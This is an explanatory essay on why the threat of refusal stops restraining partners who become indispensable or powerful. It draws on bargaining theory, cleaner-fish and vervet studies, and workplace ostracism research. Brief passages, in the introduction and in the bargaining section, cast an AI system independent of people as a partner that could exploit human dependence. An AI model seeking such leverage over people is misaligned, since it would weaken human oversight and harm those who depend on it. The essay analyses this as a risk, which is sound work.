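# Why the threat of refusal stops restraining partners who become indispensable or powerful, and what this means for AI

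## How the freedom to refuse a partner keeps that partner honest

Partner choice means choosing whom to deal with, and leaving or avoiding those who treat you badly. For example, a diner may never return to a bad restaurant, or a firm may drop a supplier that delivers late. Biologists and economists study partner choice because it can keep partners honest when no court or police force enforces a deal, since those who cheat may later find nobody willing to deal with them. An exit threat is the prospect that a mistreated partner will end the relationship. A party's outside option is what it would get by leaving, after accounting for the time, effort and money needed to find someone else.

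The threat of refusal can fail to restrain a partner. The partner may become indispensable, so hard to replace that others lose more by leaving than by putting up with mistreatment. Or it may become powerful enough to stop others from leaving, to hurt them if they do, or to do just as well without them. An AI system or the company that runs it might become either, so anyone who hopes the threat of refusal would restrain such a partner needs to know what the threat depends on. Much of what researchers know about this comes from studies of fish, wasps and coal mines.

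### Leaving and punishing

For decades, research on cooperation focused on partners who could not leave each other. The standard model was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any one round of this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Early models paired agents at random and did not let them switch partners. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* recounts that selection in these models favoured strategies such as tit for tat, which repays cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Biologists call it partner control when each player disciplines the other within the relationship in this way.

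The biologists Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, think the logic of these games ran ahead of the evidence. After almost half a century of work, they count few convincing animal examples, and later studies cast doubt on most of the early ones. In their own approach, which goes back to *Biological markets* (Noë and Hammerstein 1994), an animal decides whether to cooperate by comparing offers from several potential partners. Members of class A offer something of fixed value, and members of class B offer something whose value can vary. When Bs greatly outnumber As, and an A can easily sample offers, choosy As drive the evolution of generous Bs. Supply and demand thus determine what each side can ask for. When sampling takes more effort, it can also be stable for As to accept almost anything and for Bs to supply little.

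Noë and Hammerstein limited the model to markets where traders compete by making better offers rather than by fighting, and where nobody can take the goods by force. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, likens force in such markets to robbery and theft in human ones. These simplifications are reasonable for a bee and a flower, but they exclude partners powerful enough to seize what they want, so we can't assume the theory's encouraging results apply to such partners.

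Leaving a partner and punishing one overlap. Desertion hurts the deserted partner much as retaliation would, and Hammerstein and Noë present their theory as an extension of partner control. An organism can also leave a partner without moving away. Yucca plants depend on moths that pollinate their flowers and lay eggs in them, and a plant will abort a flower in which a moth has laid too many eggs. Biologists often call this "sanctioning", though the plant merely stops investing in a bad partner. The word "sanction" is more useful for a penalty beyond the loss of the relationship, such as a fine.

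Freedom to leave also helps cheats, who can go before anyone retaliates. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, tested whether the option to leave raises or lowers cooperation overall. In their simulations, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could end a partnership after any round and start again with someone who knew nothing of their past. A population that cooperates from the first round cannot last under these rules, because a mutant that defects and then leaves gets the highest payoff every time. A population can last if its members withhold cooperation at the start of each partnership and then cooperate with partners who stay. Even with those uncooperative opening rounds, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% across the range of settings tested. The exact figure depends on that range, but the option did not lower cooperation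 in any setting.

### Three conditions and an example

Refusal restrains a partner only if it is possible, worthwhile for the refuser, and harmful to the partner. A small calculation shows how much each condition matters.

Suppose an exploiter earns 5 a round by treating its partner honestly and 8 by cheating. The partner gets 1 a round when cheated and at least 3 when treated honestly, and it could get 3 elsewhere. It therefore stays if treated honestly but leaves after one round of cheating. The exploiter then spends 2 rounds finding a new partner and earns nothing during the search. If it always cheats, its earnings run 8, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, an average of about 2.7 a round, which is less than the 5 it would earn by being honest.

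| Change | What the victim does | Cheat's average per round | Honest average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves for 3 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Victim's outside option falls from 3 to 0.5 | Stays, since 1 beats 0.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Exploiter's search falls from 2 rounds to 0 | Leaves, and another victim takes its place | 8 | 5 |
| Victim cannot leave | Stays | 8 | 5 |

The exploiter's character and temptation are the same in every row. A victim with a poor outside option can leave, but leaving would only hurt it. When the exploiter can find a new partner without searching, the victim escapes but the exploiter loses little. A locked-in victim may have an excellent alternative but cannot leave to take it.

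If a cheat must search for *s* rounds to find a new partner after each round of cheating, it averages 8/(1 + *s*) per round. This falls below the 5 that honesty earns once *s* exceeds 0.6, so a single round of searching is enough to make honesty the better choice. The speed of detection also matters. If the search takes 2 rounds and the victim needs *k* rounds to notice the cheating and leave, the cheat averages 8*k*/(*k* + 2). When *k* is 3, the average is 4.8, so honesty is still slightly better. When *k* is 4, it is 5.3, so cheating earns more, even though the victim is able and willing to leave and the cheat then goes two rounds without earnings.

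Desertion can hurt the deserted partner even when finding a new one takes no time. In the simulations of Graser and colleagues, every deserted player has a new partner before the next round begins, but the new partner starts by withholding cooperation. Two opening rounds that yield nothing with each new partner would deter the exploiter in the table as much as two rounds of searching.

Animal studies show the same conditions. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews experiments on a coral-dwelling goby that lives in groups ranked by size, where only the largest fish breed. When researchers paired fish of nearly equal size, the larger one drove the smaller out. In intact groups, subordinates stop feeding as they approach the size that would provoke eviction. The threat of eviction holds the whole hierarchy in place even though evictions are rare in nature, so counting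 them would understate how much the threat matters.

In banded mongooses, by contrast, dominant females evict subordinates, yet subordinates show no sign of holding back from breeding to avoid it. Cant points out that evicted females can often return, so the penalty is mild, and that dominants sometimes evict females who have not bred. The threat of refusal gives partners little reason to cooperate if they may be refused anyway.

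Threats by subordinates to leave are weaker still. In many species that breed cooperatively, a subordinate does better to stay and perhaps inherit the breeding position than to leave, and Cant found little evidence that such threats win it a larger share of reproduction. But *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* reports a field experiment in which subordinates with more outside options foraged less for the group. This fits the prediction that dominants competing for helpers will accept less help in return for group membership.

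### What an outside option is worth

In the example, the victim's outside option of 3 protects it from getting less than 3, but does not obviously entitle it to more. On Cant's account, a stronger partner does best to push the weaker one's share down to just above the point where it would leave.

In economics, the outside option principle is that an alternative to a deal affects its terms only if the alternative is worth more than its holder would otherwise get from bargaining. Suppose two people divide a dollar by making alternate offers, and each loses a little by waiting. If a round's delay makes the dollar worth a tenth less to both, the player who offers first gets about 53 cents and the other about 47. As the delay shrinks, the split approaches 50–50. If one player could leave and collect 30 cents elsewhere, the split would stay the same, because both players know that nobody would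 give up 50 cents for 30. An option worth 60 cents would change the split, but only to 60–40, which is just enough to keep its holder from leaving.

The older practice gave outside options far more weight. It used the solution that John Nash proposed in 1950, which starts from a disagreement point, the payoffs *q*₁ and *q*₂ that the two sides get if bargaining fails. If a deal gives them *u*₁ and *u*₂, Nash's solution is the deal that makes (*u*₁ − *q*₁)(*u*₂ − *q*₂) as large as possible. For a dollar valued as money, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the remainder. Economists commonly entered the outside option as *q*, so a player with a 30-cent outside option would get 65 cents, and one with a 60-cent option would get 80. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions in the laboratory, and the outside option principle performed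 well against the older practice.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the correct disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. If they want to settle because delay hurts them, the disagreement point is what each side lives on during the dispute, such as the income of a firm and its workers during a strike. If they fear that some outside event will end the talks, it is what a breakdown would leave them with. The outside option enters separately, as a floor on what a party will accept. Raising a weak party's alternative from 10 cents to 40 may therefore win it nothing, while a strike fund that lets it hold out longer can improve its terms at once.

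The principle depends on the rules of bargaining. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), it holds when a player can leave only after hearing and rejecting an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to improve its terms. If a player can leave after its own offer is rejected, as someone might by hanging up the telephone, several outcomes are possible. In some of them, the other side believes that the offer is final and gives way.

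A disagreement point can also include harm. In a later model of Nash's, both sides begin by committing themselves to what they will do if talks fail. Suppose one player can destroy 40 cents of the other's money at no cost to itself. The disagreement point becomes 0 and −40, and Nash's formula gives the threatening player 70 cents of the dollar without it having to carry out the threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein stress that the commitment must be binding, because an opponent can ignore a threat that its maker would not want to carry out. But the result explains why leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it, can work against the party that would like to refuse. An AI that had become independent of people could gain both because it would lose little from a breakdown and because people would lose a great deal.

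### How a replaceable partner stops being replaceable

The drop in the victim's outside option from 3 to 0.5 was assumed in the example, but in commerce the deal itself often causes such a drop. Oliver Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, attributes this to specific assets, meaning equipment, sites or skills that become less productive if their owner has to use them for anyone else. A buyer may begin with many bidders, but once buyer and supplier have invested in dealing with each other, few alternatives remain, both during the contract and at renewal. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

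In UBS's profile *Oliver Williamson*, the economist Oliver Hart uses a coal mine to illustrate how partners lose their alternatives. Many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, and they compete to do so. Once one of them has built there, the others are no longer competing, and the plant can get coal from elsewhere only by paying to ship it in. The plant gave up its outside option by choosing a partner and adapting to it, without anyone cheating or seizing anything.

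Some of this dependence is visible when the contract is signed, but some builds up unnoticed as staff learn on the job and their knowledge comes to fit only one supplier's product. The dependence may run both ways, giving each side something to lose. In the worked example, that would lengthen the exploiter's search as well as worsen the victim's alternative. Williamson's remedies for this dependence are for firms to write longer contracts backed by commitments that would be costly to break, or for one firm to buy the other. A buyer can also have the product redesigned to be less specific, accepting some loss of performance from the start to keep its freedom to leave.

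People who cannot leave can still complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and protesting from within "voice". Voice carries more weight when people could also leave, but easy exit can weaken it, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first. His example was the Nigerian railway, which lost its most demanding customers to trucks and did not improve, because they were no longer there to complain and public money made the lost revenue bearable. In the terms used here, refusal was possible and worthwhile for the customers but cost the railway too little.

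### When there is nothing to compare

Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021), in *Nothing better to do?*, give reason to doubt that a large supply of potential partners is enough to keep a partner honest. They simulated individuals moving among patches of food that groups could exploit together. Each individual could see how many others were on a patch and how much they were contributing, and it moved to whichever patch it rated best. It could not adjust its own contribution to theirs, which ruled out retaliation and left partner choice as the only means of encouraging cooperation. Contributing 10 units would have been best for the group, but pure self-interest favoured 5.

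With 100 individuals and patches best worked in pairs, contributions rose above the selfish level only when there were at least 50 patches, enough for every pair to have its own. With fewer patches, all of them were crowded and another partner did harm, so individuals gained nothing by attracting one. Adding individuals also caused crowding, and on 20 patches cooperation evolved only when the population was between roughly 2 and 40. Cooperation never evolved when the best group size was three or more, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to each member's small effect on the quality of its group. Penalizing individuals for moving also reduced cooperation.

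These results suggest that partner choice requires a supply of comparable opportunities, and an opportunity often consists of a partner plus something to do together. In a town with one mine and a thousand job-seekers, the mine can choose among many workers, but the job-seekers have no other employer to compare it with. Ecoffet and colleagues use this to explain why nobody has shown partner choice at work when chimpanzees or lions hunt together. They concede that such choice may just be hard to detect in the wild, and a simulation cannot settle whether it is. Their account does fit the cases where biologists have found strong market effects. In most of these, the partner is itself the opportunity, as a cleaner fish is to a fish with parasites.

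## Cleaner fish and vervet monkeys: what happens when partners become scarce

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a small fish of Indo-Pacific reefs that eats the parasites of other fish. An adult keeps to a few cubic metres of water, its cleaning station. Its "clients" swim there and hold still while it picks over their skin and gills. A cleaner inspects an average of 2,297 clients and eats an average of 1,218 parasites a day, according to *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish*. But cleaners prefer to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. When researchers put an anaesthetized, parasite-free surgeonfish in an aquarium, most cleaners scraped its surface and left the prawns offered as an alternative. A conscious client jolts when a cleaner bites it, so observers count jolts to estimate how often cleaners cheat by eating mucus.

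Most clients cannot cheat in return, because about 85% of client species graze or eat plankton and gain nothing by attacking a cleaner. They can swim away, but how much that helps them should depend on how many other cleaners there are.

### Who waits and who gets bitten

Some client fish, called visitors, range widely enough to reach several cleaning stations, while residents have small territories and a single cleaner. A 2003 chapter by Redouan Bshary and Ronald Noë, also called *Biological markets*, brings together years of observations on an Egyptian reef. When a visitor and a resident sought inspection at the same moment, the cleaner took the visitor first in 65 of 66 cases. The visitor was the smaller fish in 21 of those cases, so the cleaner wasn't choosing the bigger meal.

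Visitors do switch stations after poor service. Bshary and Schäffer (2002) followed long-nosed parrotfish for up to two hours each. The typical fish returned to the same station for its next inspection 60% of the time, but never did so if the cleaner had ignored it in favour of another client. Parrotfish also returned after 65% of visits that ended peacefully, but after a bite they went to another station about 90% of the time.

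A laboratory experiment ruled out the possibility that cleaners serve visitors first only because they taste better. Bshary and Grutter offered cleaners two plates with equal amounts of shrimp and removed the "visitor" plate if the cleaner began with the "resident" plate. Cleaners soon learned to start with the visitor plate, typically in 80% of trials.

This is what market theory predicts. The theory also predicts that cleaners will bite residents more often than visitors, but that prediction fails. Residents jolt more than harmless visitors on average, but they also tend to be smaller, and Bshary found no significant difference between residents and visitors of similar size.

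Bshary and Noë explain this by how residents respond to bites. In more than 60% of their responses, they chase the cleaner. A chase nearly always ends the visit, so the client loses the rest of its cleaning and the cleaner loses the rest of its meal. When the two meet again a few minutes later, the cleaner bites less. Across 36 client species, the median jolt rate in the visit after a chase was zero, against about five per 100 seconds normally. The chase is a sanction in the strict sense because it penalizes the cleaner beyond the lost meal, and it lets a resident punish its cleaner without giving it up. Going without a cleaner would harm the resident. On reefs that researchers kept free of cleaners for eight and a half years, resident fish became 37% less abundant than on reefs with cleaners.

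Bshary also moved cleaners 200 to 400 metres along the coast, to clients that had almost certainly never met them. Visitors, which could go elsewhere, treated the newcomers normally from the start. Residents at first fled from them or chased them without provocation. The newcomers built trust by not biting the residents and by stroking them with their fins in about 80% of encounters. This stroking calms clients, but a cleaner cannot feed while doing it.

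The threat of leaving also comes from fish that are only watching. Clients that saw a peaceful visit almost always invited inspection themselves, but after seeing a conflict they typically did so only 15% of the time. Cleaners tended to bite less when more visitors were watching, a pattern that held for 15 of 16 client species. When residents were watching, it held for only 9 of 14, which could easily be chance.

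Having several cleaners within reach helps a client only if it can switch between them. Two visitor species sometimes arrive in large schools, and the fish in these schools jolted about 20 times per 100 seconds, four times as often as lone members of the same species. Bshary and Noë suggest that a fish in a school stays as long as the school does, even when the cleaner bites it.

### A model of when to leave

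The threat of leaving can also work without any chasing. Bshary and Grutter (2005) gave cleaners plates with a preferred food and a less preferred one, and took the plate away when a fish ate the preferred food. The cleaners learned to eat more of the less preferred food. In *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (2008), Johnstone and Bshary modelled how far this threat depends on the numbers of cleaners and clients, assuming that clients can leave but cannot chase.

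In each encounter, the cleaner chooses a level of exploitation, *x*, and the client chooses how long to stay, *t*. Without exploitation, each side gains 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1 as the parasites run out. If *k* is 1, a visit of one time unit yields 63% of the possible benefit and a visit of two units yields 86%. A larger *k* describes a client with more parasites, so the benefit takes longer to level off.

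Exploitation reduces the client's payoff by *xt* and raises the cleaner's by *cxt*, where *c* is the temptation to cheat. The client therefore gets 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*) − *xt* from a visit, and the cleaner gets 1 − e^(−*t*/*k*) + *cxt*. Each fish's success depends on its average gain over time, which is its payoff from a visit divided by the total time it spends on the visit and then looking for another partner.

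Search times depend on how many potential partners there are and on how many of them are free. If *T*ₑ is the cleaner's search time and *T*ᵥ the client's, then

*T*ₑ = (1/*a*ₑ) × (*t* + *T*ᵥ)/*T*ᵥ and *T*ᵥ = (1/*a*ᵥ) × (*t* + *T*ₑ)/*T*ₑ.

Here *a*ₑ rises with the number of clients and *a*ᵥ with the number of cleaners. The fractions allow for partners that are busy with someone else.

The client's rule for leaving comes from the theory of foraging, which treats a cleaner like a berry bush. An animal should leave a bush once the next minute there would yield less than it gets per minute on average, walking between bushes included. For the client, that moment comes when

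(1/*k*)e^(−*t*/*k*) − *x* = *w*,

where *w* is its long-run average rate of gain. If cleaners are scarce, the client spends more of its life searching, *w* falls, and it pays to put up with more from the cleaner at hand.

The table below applies these equations to visits of one time unit, with *k* = 1 and *a*ₑ + *a*ᵥ = 1. The last column gives the level of exploitation at which a client should stay for exactly one unit. At any higher level, it should leave sooner.

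| Clients to cleaners | Cleaner's search | Client's search | Exploitation clients accept for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| 1 to 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.34 |

When cleaners are scarce, clients gain less by refusing, so they tolerate nearly twice as much exploitation in the bottom row as in the top one. Refusal also hurts the cleaner less, because it needs only a sixth of the time to replace a client that leaves.

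Johnstone and Bshary solved numerically for the combination of *x* and *t* at which neither side would gain by deviating. Exploitation rises smoothly as cleaners become scarcer. When clients are scarce and the temptation to bite is weak, the stable level of exploitation is zero. When cleaners are very scarce, they bite even if mucus is worth nothing to them (*c* = 0). They want shorter visits than their clients do, and a bite gets rid of a half-cleaned client and makes room for a fresh one.

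In this way a partner becomes indispensable gradually, but there is a limit to how high *x* can go. A client gains at a rate of 1/*k* in the first moment of a visit, so it would leave at once if *x* reached 1/*k*. However rare cleaners become, a client that is free to go never stays for a visit that makes it worse off than no visit.

The ceiling disappears when the cleaner can stop the client from leaving. Johnstone and Bshary added a parameter *s*, between 0 and 1, for how much control the cleaner has over when the client leaves, which it might exert by chasing a client that tries to go. The client then gets away only when its loss from staying another moment is more than *s*/(1 − *s*) times the cleaner's gain. The client can leave whenever it wants if *s* is 0, but if *s* is 0.75, its loss must be more than three times the cleaner's gain.

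As *s* rises, exploitation increases until the clients' average payoff drops below zero and the cleaner becomes a parasite. Once *s* reaches a second, higher threshold, exploitation increases without limit, because the client cannot escape whatever the cleaner does. Cleaners reach that threshold more easily when they are rare and strongly tempted, so scarcity and power reinforce each other.

### Reefs that lost their cleaners

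*Marine Cleaning Mutualism Defies Standard Logic of Supply and Demand* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2022) describes a direct field test in which the prediction about scarcity did poorly. In 2015, the researchers removed 31 cleaners, almost half the population, from an isolated reef at Lizard Island on the Great Barrier Reef. They filmed 23 of the remaining cleaners before the removal and a month later, along with 22 cleaners on an undisturbed reef 135 metres away. They expected the remaining cleaners to bite more and stroke less because each had more clients.

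Neither changed detectably. The remaining cleaners had about 24 more interactions per half hour with large clients, which are mostly visitors, but the difference from the undisturbed reef was not quite statistically significant.

The experiment involved one reef and 45 fish, so it could have missed a modest effect. For large clients, the 95% confidence interval for the change relative to the undisturbed reef runs from 1.3 fewer jolts per 100 seconds to 1.2 more. If the normal rate is near five jolts per 100 seconds, as Bshary recorded in Egypt, the data fit poorly with a doubling of bites but are quite compatible with a 20% rise.

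Clients were still worse off. In a parallel study of the same removal, Demairé and colleagues found that residents near the emptied stations had a lower share of red cells in their blood, a sign of more blood-sucking parasites. The quality of cleaning hadn't changed, but clients got less of it because the remaining cleaners had not made up for the missing ones.

Triki and colleagues think the older theory left out appetite. When cleaners become rare, each one finds more food and gains less from another bite of mucus, which discourages biting. But its clients also carry more parasites, so they are less likely to leave when it bites, which encourages biting. In Triki and colleagues' model, biting can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which change is faster. The model is therefore compatible with their result, but it would also have been compatible with the opposite result.

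A much larger loss of cleaners followed in 2016, when coral bleaching struck the same area after a series of cyclones. Cleaner numbers fell by 80% and client numbers by about 60%, leaving fewer cleaners for each client. Cleaners had given visitors priority over residents because visitors could choose among cleaners. Triki and colleagues report that where cleaners are scarce, visitors become more willing to wait and lose that priority.

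The cleaners' behaviour changed as well. Triki (2019), in *The cognitive ecology of the cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus*, tested cleaners in the laboratory on whether they served visitors first and whether they behaved well in front of onlookers. At sites where cleaners had once done well, those caught after the disturbances did badly. The numbers of cleaners and large clients rise and fall together across these reefs, and Triki thought the ratio between them was a poor explanation for the change. This makes it doubtful that the cleaners did badly because they no longer had to compete for clients.

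### Well-fed cleaners and needy clients

If appetite is the missing factor, a cleaner that has just eaten should treat clients differently from a hungry one. In *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging*, Triki, Li Richter and colleagues (2025) found that recently fed cleaners usually treat real clients better. A simple view of leverage predicts the opposite, since a fed cleaner has less to lose if a client leaves.

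They first re-examined observations of 16 cleaners on the Egyptian reef, looking for times when a cleaner had just served at least three visitors in a row, for a minute or more in total. Residents that came next jolted less than residents did at other times. In three aquarium experiments, clients also jolted less when the cleaner had eaten recently than when it had last eaten the previous afternoon. One of these experiments compared three client species, and the effect was clear in two but absent in the third, a damselfish.

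Triki and colleagues explain this by the risk of losing future meals. A full cleaner gains little from a bite, but the client is just as likely to flee or give chase. The same client will also be back in 10 to 40 minutes, when the cleaner will probably be hungry again. These cleaners needed clients less only for the moment, whereas a later section models an AI that doesn't need its partners at all.

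The result was different when the temptation was strong. Four further experiments used plates of food instead of clients. Prawn represented mucus, a less attractive mixture of prawn and fish flakes represented parasites, and the plate was taken away when the cleaner ate prawn. Well-fed cleaners cooperated more than hungry ones in the 2004 experiment and less in the 2017 one, and the first of two experiments in 2018 found no clear difference. The brand of flakes had varied over the years, so in the last experiment the team controlled how unpleasant the mixture was. With 40% flakes, which made the prawn much more tempting than the mixture, well-fed cleaners cooperated less than hungry ones. With 10% flakes, there was no significant difference.

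Triki and colleagues conclude that being well fed makes cleaners more cooperative when temptation is low and less cooperative when it is high. The one experiment that varied temptation clearly supports only the second claim. The first rests on the 2004 experiment, the trials with real clients and a mathematical model. The second claim is worrying because it suggests that a partner with little need of others may become less considerate when temptation is high.

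A year later, *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of the client's need for cleaning. In the model, a client knows how many parasites it has, but the cleaner does not. Each moment of cleaning benefits the client less than the one before, and the client leaves once the harm from biting outweighs the benefit of cleaning. The cleaner does best to bite a lot at the start and less as the visit goes on. The early biting drives away clients that hardly needed cleaning, but the cleaner gains more from biting the needy ones than it loses when the others leave.

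Cleaners on the reefs of Moorea, in French Polynesia, behaved this way. In visits with at least two jolts, the time between the first and second jolts was about 38% longer than the time from the start of the visit to the first jolt. Laboratory tests with plates showed the same pattern. The related species *Labroides bicolor* also showed it, even though it roams over large areas and may not meet the same client again, so concern about the next visit is unlikely to be the main cause.

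This evidence supports the mechanism behind the 2008 model, though it doesn't test what happens when cleaners become scarce. Cleaners adjust how much they bite to how ready the client is to leave, and the clients that most need cleaning put up with the most biting.

### Clients that cannot get away

The prediction about power has held up better. Bshary and Noë report in *Marine cleaning mutualisms provide new insights in biological market dynamics* that the clients that jolt the most are those that accelerate slowly and turn badly. The extreme case is a pufferfish, a poor swimmer, that jolted in every interaction and at almost every touch from an adult cleaner. It apparently lost mucus without getting rid of any parasites. These pufferfish avoid adult cleaners but sometimes stray within their reach.

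A second comparison is between two species of cleaner. *L. bicolor* roams, so it can approach clients that have not come to it and follow those that flee. Its clients jolt more often than those of *L. dimidiatus*, and it has more scales in its stomach. It cheats less in the core of its range, where local clients can seek it out or avoid it, than at the edges.

The species and places compared here also differ in other ways. Roche and colleagues measured how well clients manoeuvre and found it no more important in explaining jolts than choice of cleaners, body size, parasite load or mucus. But there is also experimental support from *Power and temptation cause shifts between exploitation and cooperation* (Gingins and colleagues, 2013), which showed that the threat of ending a visit early could by itself make cleaners eat the food they liked less.

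Power can also lie with the client. Predatory clients large enough to eat a cleaner hardly ever jolt, whether they can reach one cleaning station or several. In hundreds of observations, Bshary has never seen a predator try to eat a cleaner during a visit. The threat works without being carried out, as it does with the gobies that stop feeding to avoid eviction.

Bshary and Noë disagree about whether a cleaner that bites off mucus is cheating. Bshary says it is, because the bite benefits the cleaner at the client's expense and would become the norm if clients did nothing about it. Noë thinks a cleaner that will serve a client only if it can take some mucus is asking a price, and prices vary with the market. On his view, a cleaner that bites more when cleaners are scarce may just be charging the market price. Client jolts alone cannot settle the disagreement, because the bite that Bshary calls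 cheating is the same act that Noë calls a price.

### The price of opening a container

*Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers* (Fruteau, Voelkl and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with two wild groups of vervet monkeys in South Africa. It measured, on its own, how much the monkeys groomed one another in return for food. Time spent grooming is time lost for finding food and watching for predators, as National Geographic's *Monkeynomics* points out. A monkey therefore does best to groom no more than it has to.

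After seven months of observation, the researchers set out containers that each held five pieces of apple, visible through a mesh but out of reach. In each group, they trained one low-ranking female to open a container, which let the others get at the apples too. Her companions began to groom her more, relative to how much she groomed them. The researchers then introduced a second female who could open a container. In both groups, the second female also gained grooming, while the first lost part of her earlier gain. The news release *Monkey economy works* (2009) reports that the first female's market value halved.

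The first female was still providing the same thing as before, and the only change was that she now had a competitor. The fall in the grooming she received is therefore good evidence that the vervets had groomed her more because she was the only provider. Two groups are a small sample, but her grooming fell in both.

The experiment provides much less evidence about cheating. The reported measure is how much the others groomed the provider, so the results don't show whether a female who knew she was irreplaceable would start to hold back apples, or whether the group would tolerate it. A sole supplier can receive more grooming and still provide all the food the others expect in return. Cleaner fish present the harder problem, because a cleaner can eat a client's parasites and also bite the client.

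The providers did refuse to work under some conditions, and higher-ranking monkeys changed their behaviour in response. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a parrot study based on the design of this research, describes how this happened in the two wild groups and a captive one. High-ranking vervets could take most of the food once a container was open, so the trained females would not open it while any of their superiors were close by. Each female had three, five or eight superiors, depending on the group. One after another, starting with the highest in rank, these superiors learned to wait about 10 metres away.

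Any of these animals could have pushed her off the apples, but their rank did not help them open the container. If she refused to open it, they would lose the whole meal, while she would lose little because they would have eaten most of the food anyway.

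## Valuable people who are not shunned: experiments, workplaces and hunter-gatherer bands

The trained vervet gained grooming because the others needed her, but nobody tested whether they would have tolerated cheating from her. Researchers have come closer to testing this in people, by looking at whether groups are more lenient with rule-breakers who contribute a lot.

### Games with a choice of partner

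In *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016), Pat Barclay and Nichola Raihani had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with or without the option of changing partners. People cooperated more when they could change partners.

Beliefs about whether others can leave may matter too. Arai et al. (2022) ran an experiment with 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Those who thought that people around them could easily find new partners repaid cooperation more and punished less. Participants noticed a cue about whether players could switch partners in the experiment, but their behaviour depended more on how they saw their own society. The link between these beliefs and behaviour is a correlation, so a generally trusting outlook might explain part of it.

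*Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (Debove, André and Baumard, 2015) combined an experiment with simulations and a mathematical model. In all three, partner choice led to equal shares only when partners had equally good outside options.

Groups can also expel members. *The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers* (Meral, Heerdink and van Kleef, 2025) reviews games in which players contribute to a common fund and can exclude one another. Players contribute more when exclusion is possible, and those who return after being voted out contribute more than before. In an experiment with young fishers in Ghana, the threat of ostracism reduced overfishing.

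A group may lose much more by excluding its most productive member than by excluding a low contributor. Suppose five hunters share their meat equally. Four of them bring in 10 kilograms a week each, and the fifth catches 30 but hides 10. The five share 60 kilograms and get 12 each. Without him, the other four would share 40 and get 10 each. They would gain by expelling him only if he hid more than 20 kilograms. If he caught only 10, they would gain by expelling him for hiding any of it.

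The best hunter's protection depends on how hard he is to replace. If the group could replace him with someone who also caught 30 kilograms and shared it all, it would gain by expelling him as soon as he hid anything. The expulsion games show that groups exclude ordinary cheats, but they don't show whether a group would keep a cheat as valuable as the best hunter.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) made players unequal in their power to punish, though not in what they produced. Strong and weak players played a repeated prisoner's dilemma together that allowed punishment but not expulsion. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Also punishing them did not help further and sometimes made matters worse, so people who cannot leave may not be able to rely on punishment instead.

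### Colleagues who perform well and behave badly

Quade, Greenbaum and Petrenko (2017) studied whether good performance protects unethical employees from ostracism. Meral and colleagues report that coworkers were less likely to ostracize unethical employees who performed well. Ostracism at work can be as mild as ignoring someone's emails or avoiding eye contact in meetings. Teams usually cannot fire or transfer a member, so they have less power over a wrongdoer than a village that cuts off a household.

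Supervisors seem to make similar allowances. In a survey of doctors and an experiment with written scenarios, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2021, *Performance matters*) found that supervisors were more willing to accept an unethical employee socially if the employee was a high performer. They attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual moral standards do not apply.

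Meral and colleagues think high performers escape ostracism because they are useful to work with. A survey of pairs of coworkers fits this explanation, since people were more likely to ostracize a rude colleague if they gained little from that person. But useful colleagues may also be better at avoiding blame. Other surveys found less ostracism of people with good social or political skills, and someone with those skills might hide misconduct or explain it away.

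Surveys have trouble separating these possibilities. The widely used Workplace Ostracism Scale measures how often people are left out or ignored, but not why. Poor performance can lead to ostracism even when the employee has done nothing wrong. Ostracism can also lead to misconduct, since experiments have found that people cheat more after others exclude them. To show that the threat of refusal had stopped restraining high performers, researchers would need to find both that colleagues shun high performers less and that high performers behaved worse once they became valuable.

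Good performance can also provoke hostility. In a later study by Quade and others, ethical employees felt worse about an unethical colleague who outperformed them, according to Keller Center's *The Risks of Ethical Behavior*. Baylor University's *Feelings of Ethical Superiority Can Lead to Workplace Ostracism, Social Undermining* links those feelings to ostracizing the colleague and trying to undermine them. Honest high performers may be ostracized too. Rutgers' *Avoiding the Workplace Mediocrity Trap* describes research by Cong Liu in which teams with a lot of envy often ostracized their best members.

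These findings may be compatible with the earlier ones, because a colleague who brings in business is valuable to people who share the proceeds but a rival to anyone competing for the same promotion. If this explains the difference, being productive protects a wrongdoer only when the people who could refuse to deal with him benefit from what he produces.

### Financial advisers who find another employer

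Wrongdoers can escape ostracism for reasons unrelated to their value. Others may not know what they did, or may not mind. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) has unusually good data for examining both possibilities. It uses the employment and disciplinary records of about 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Advisers must disclose customer complaints and regulatory actions, which anyone can look up on a public website.

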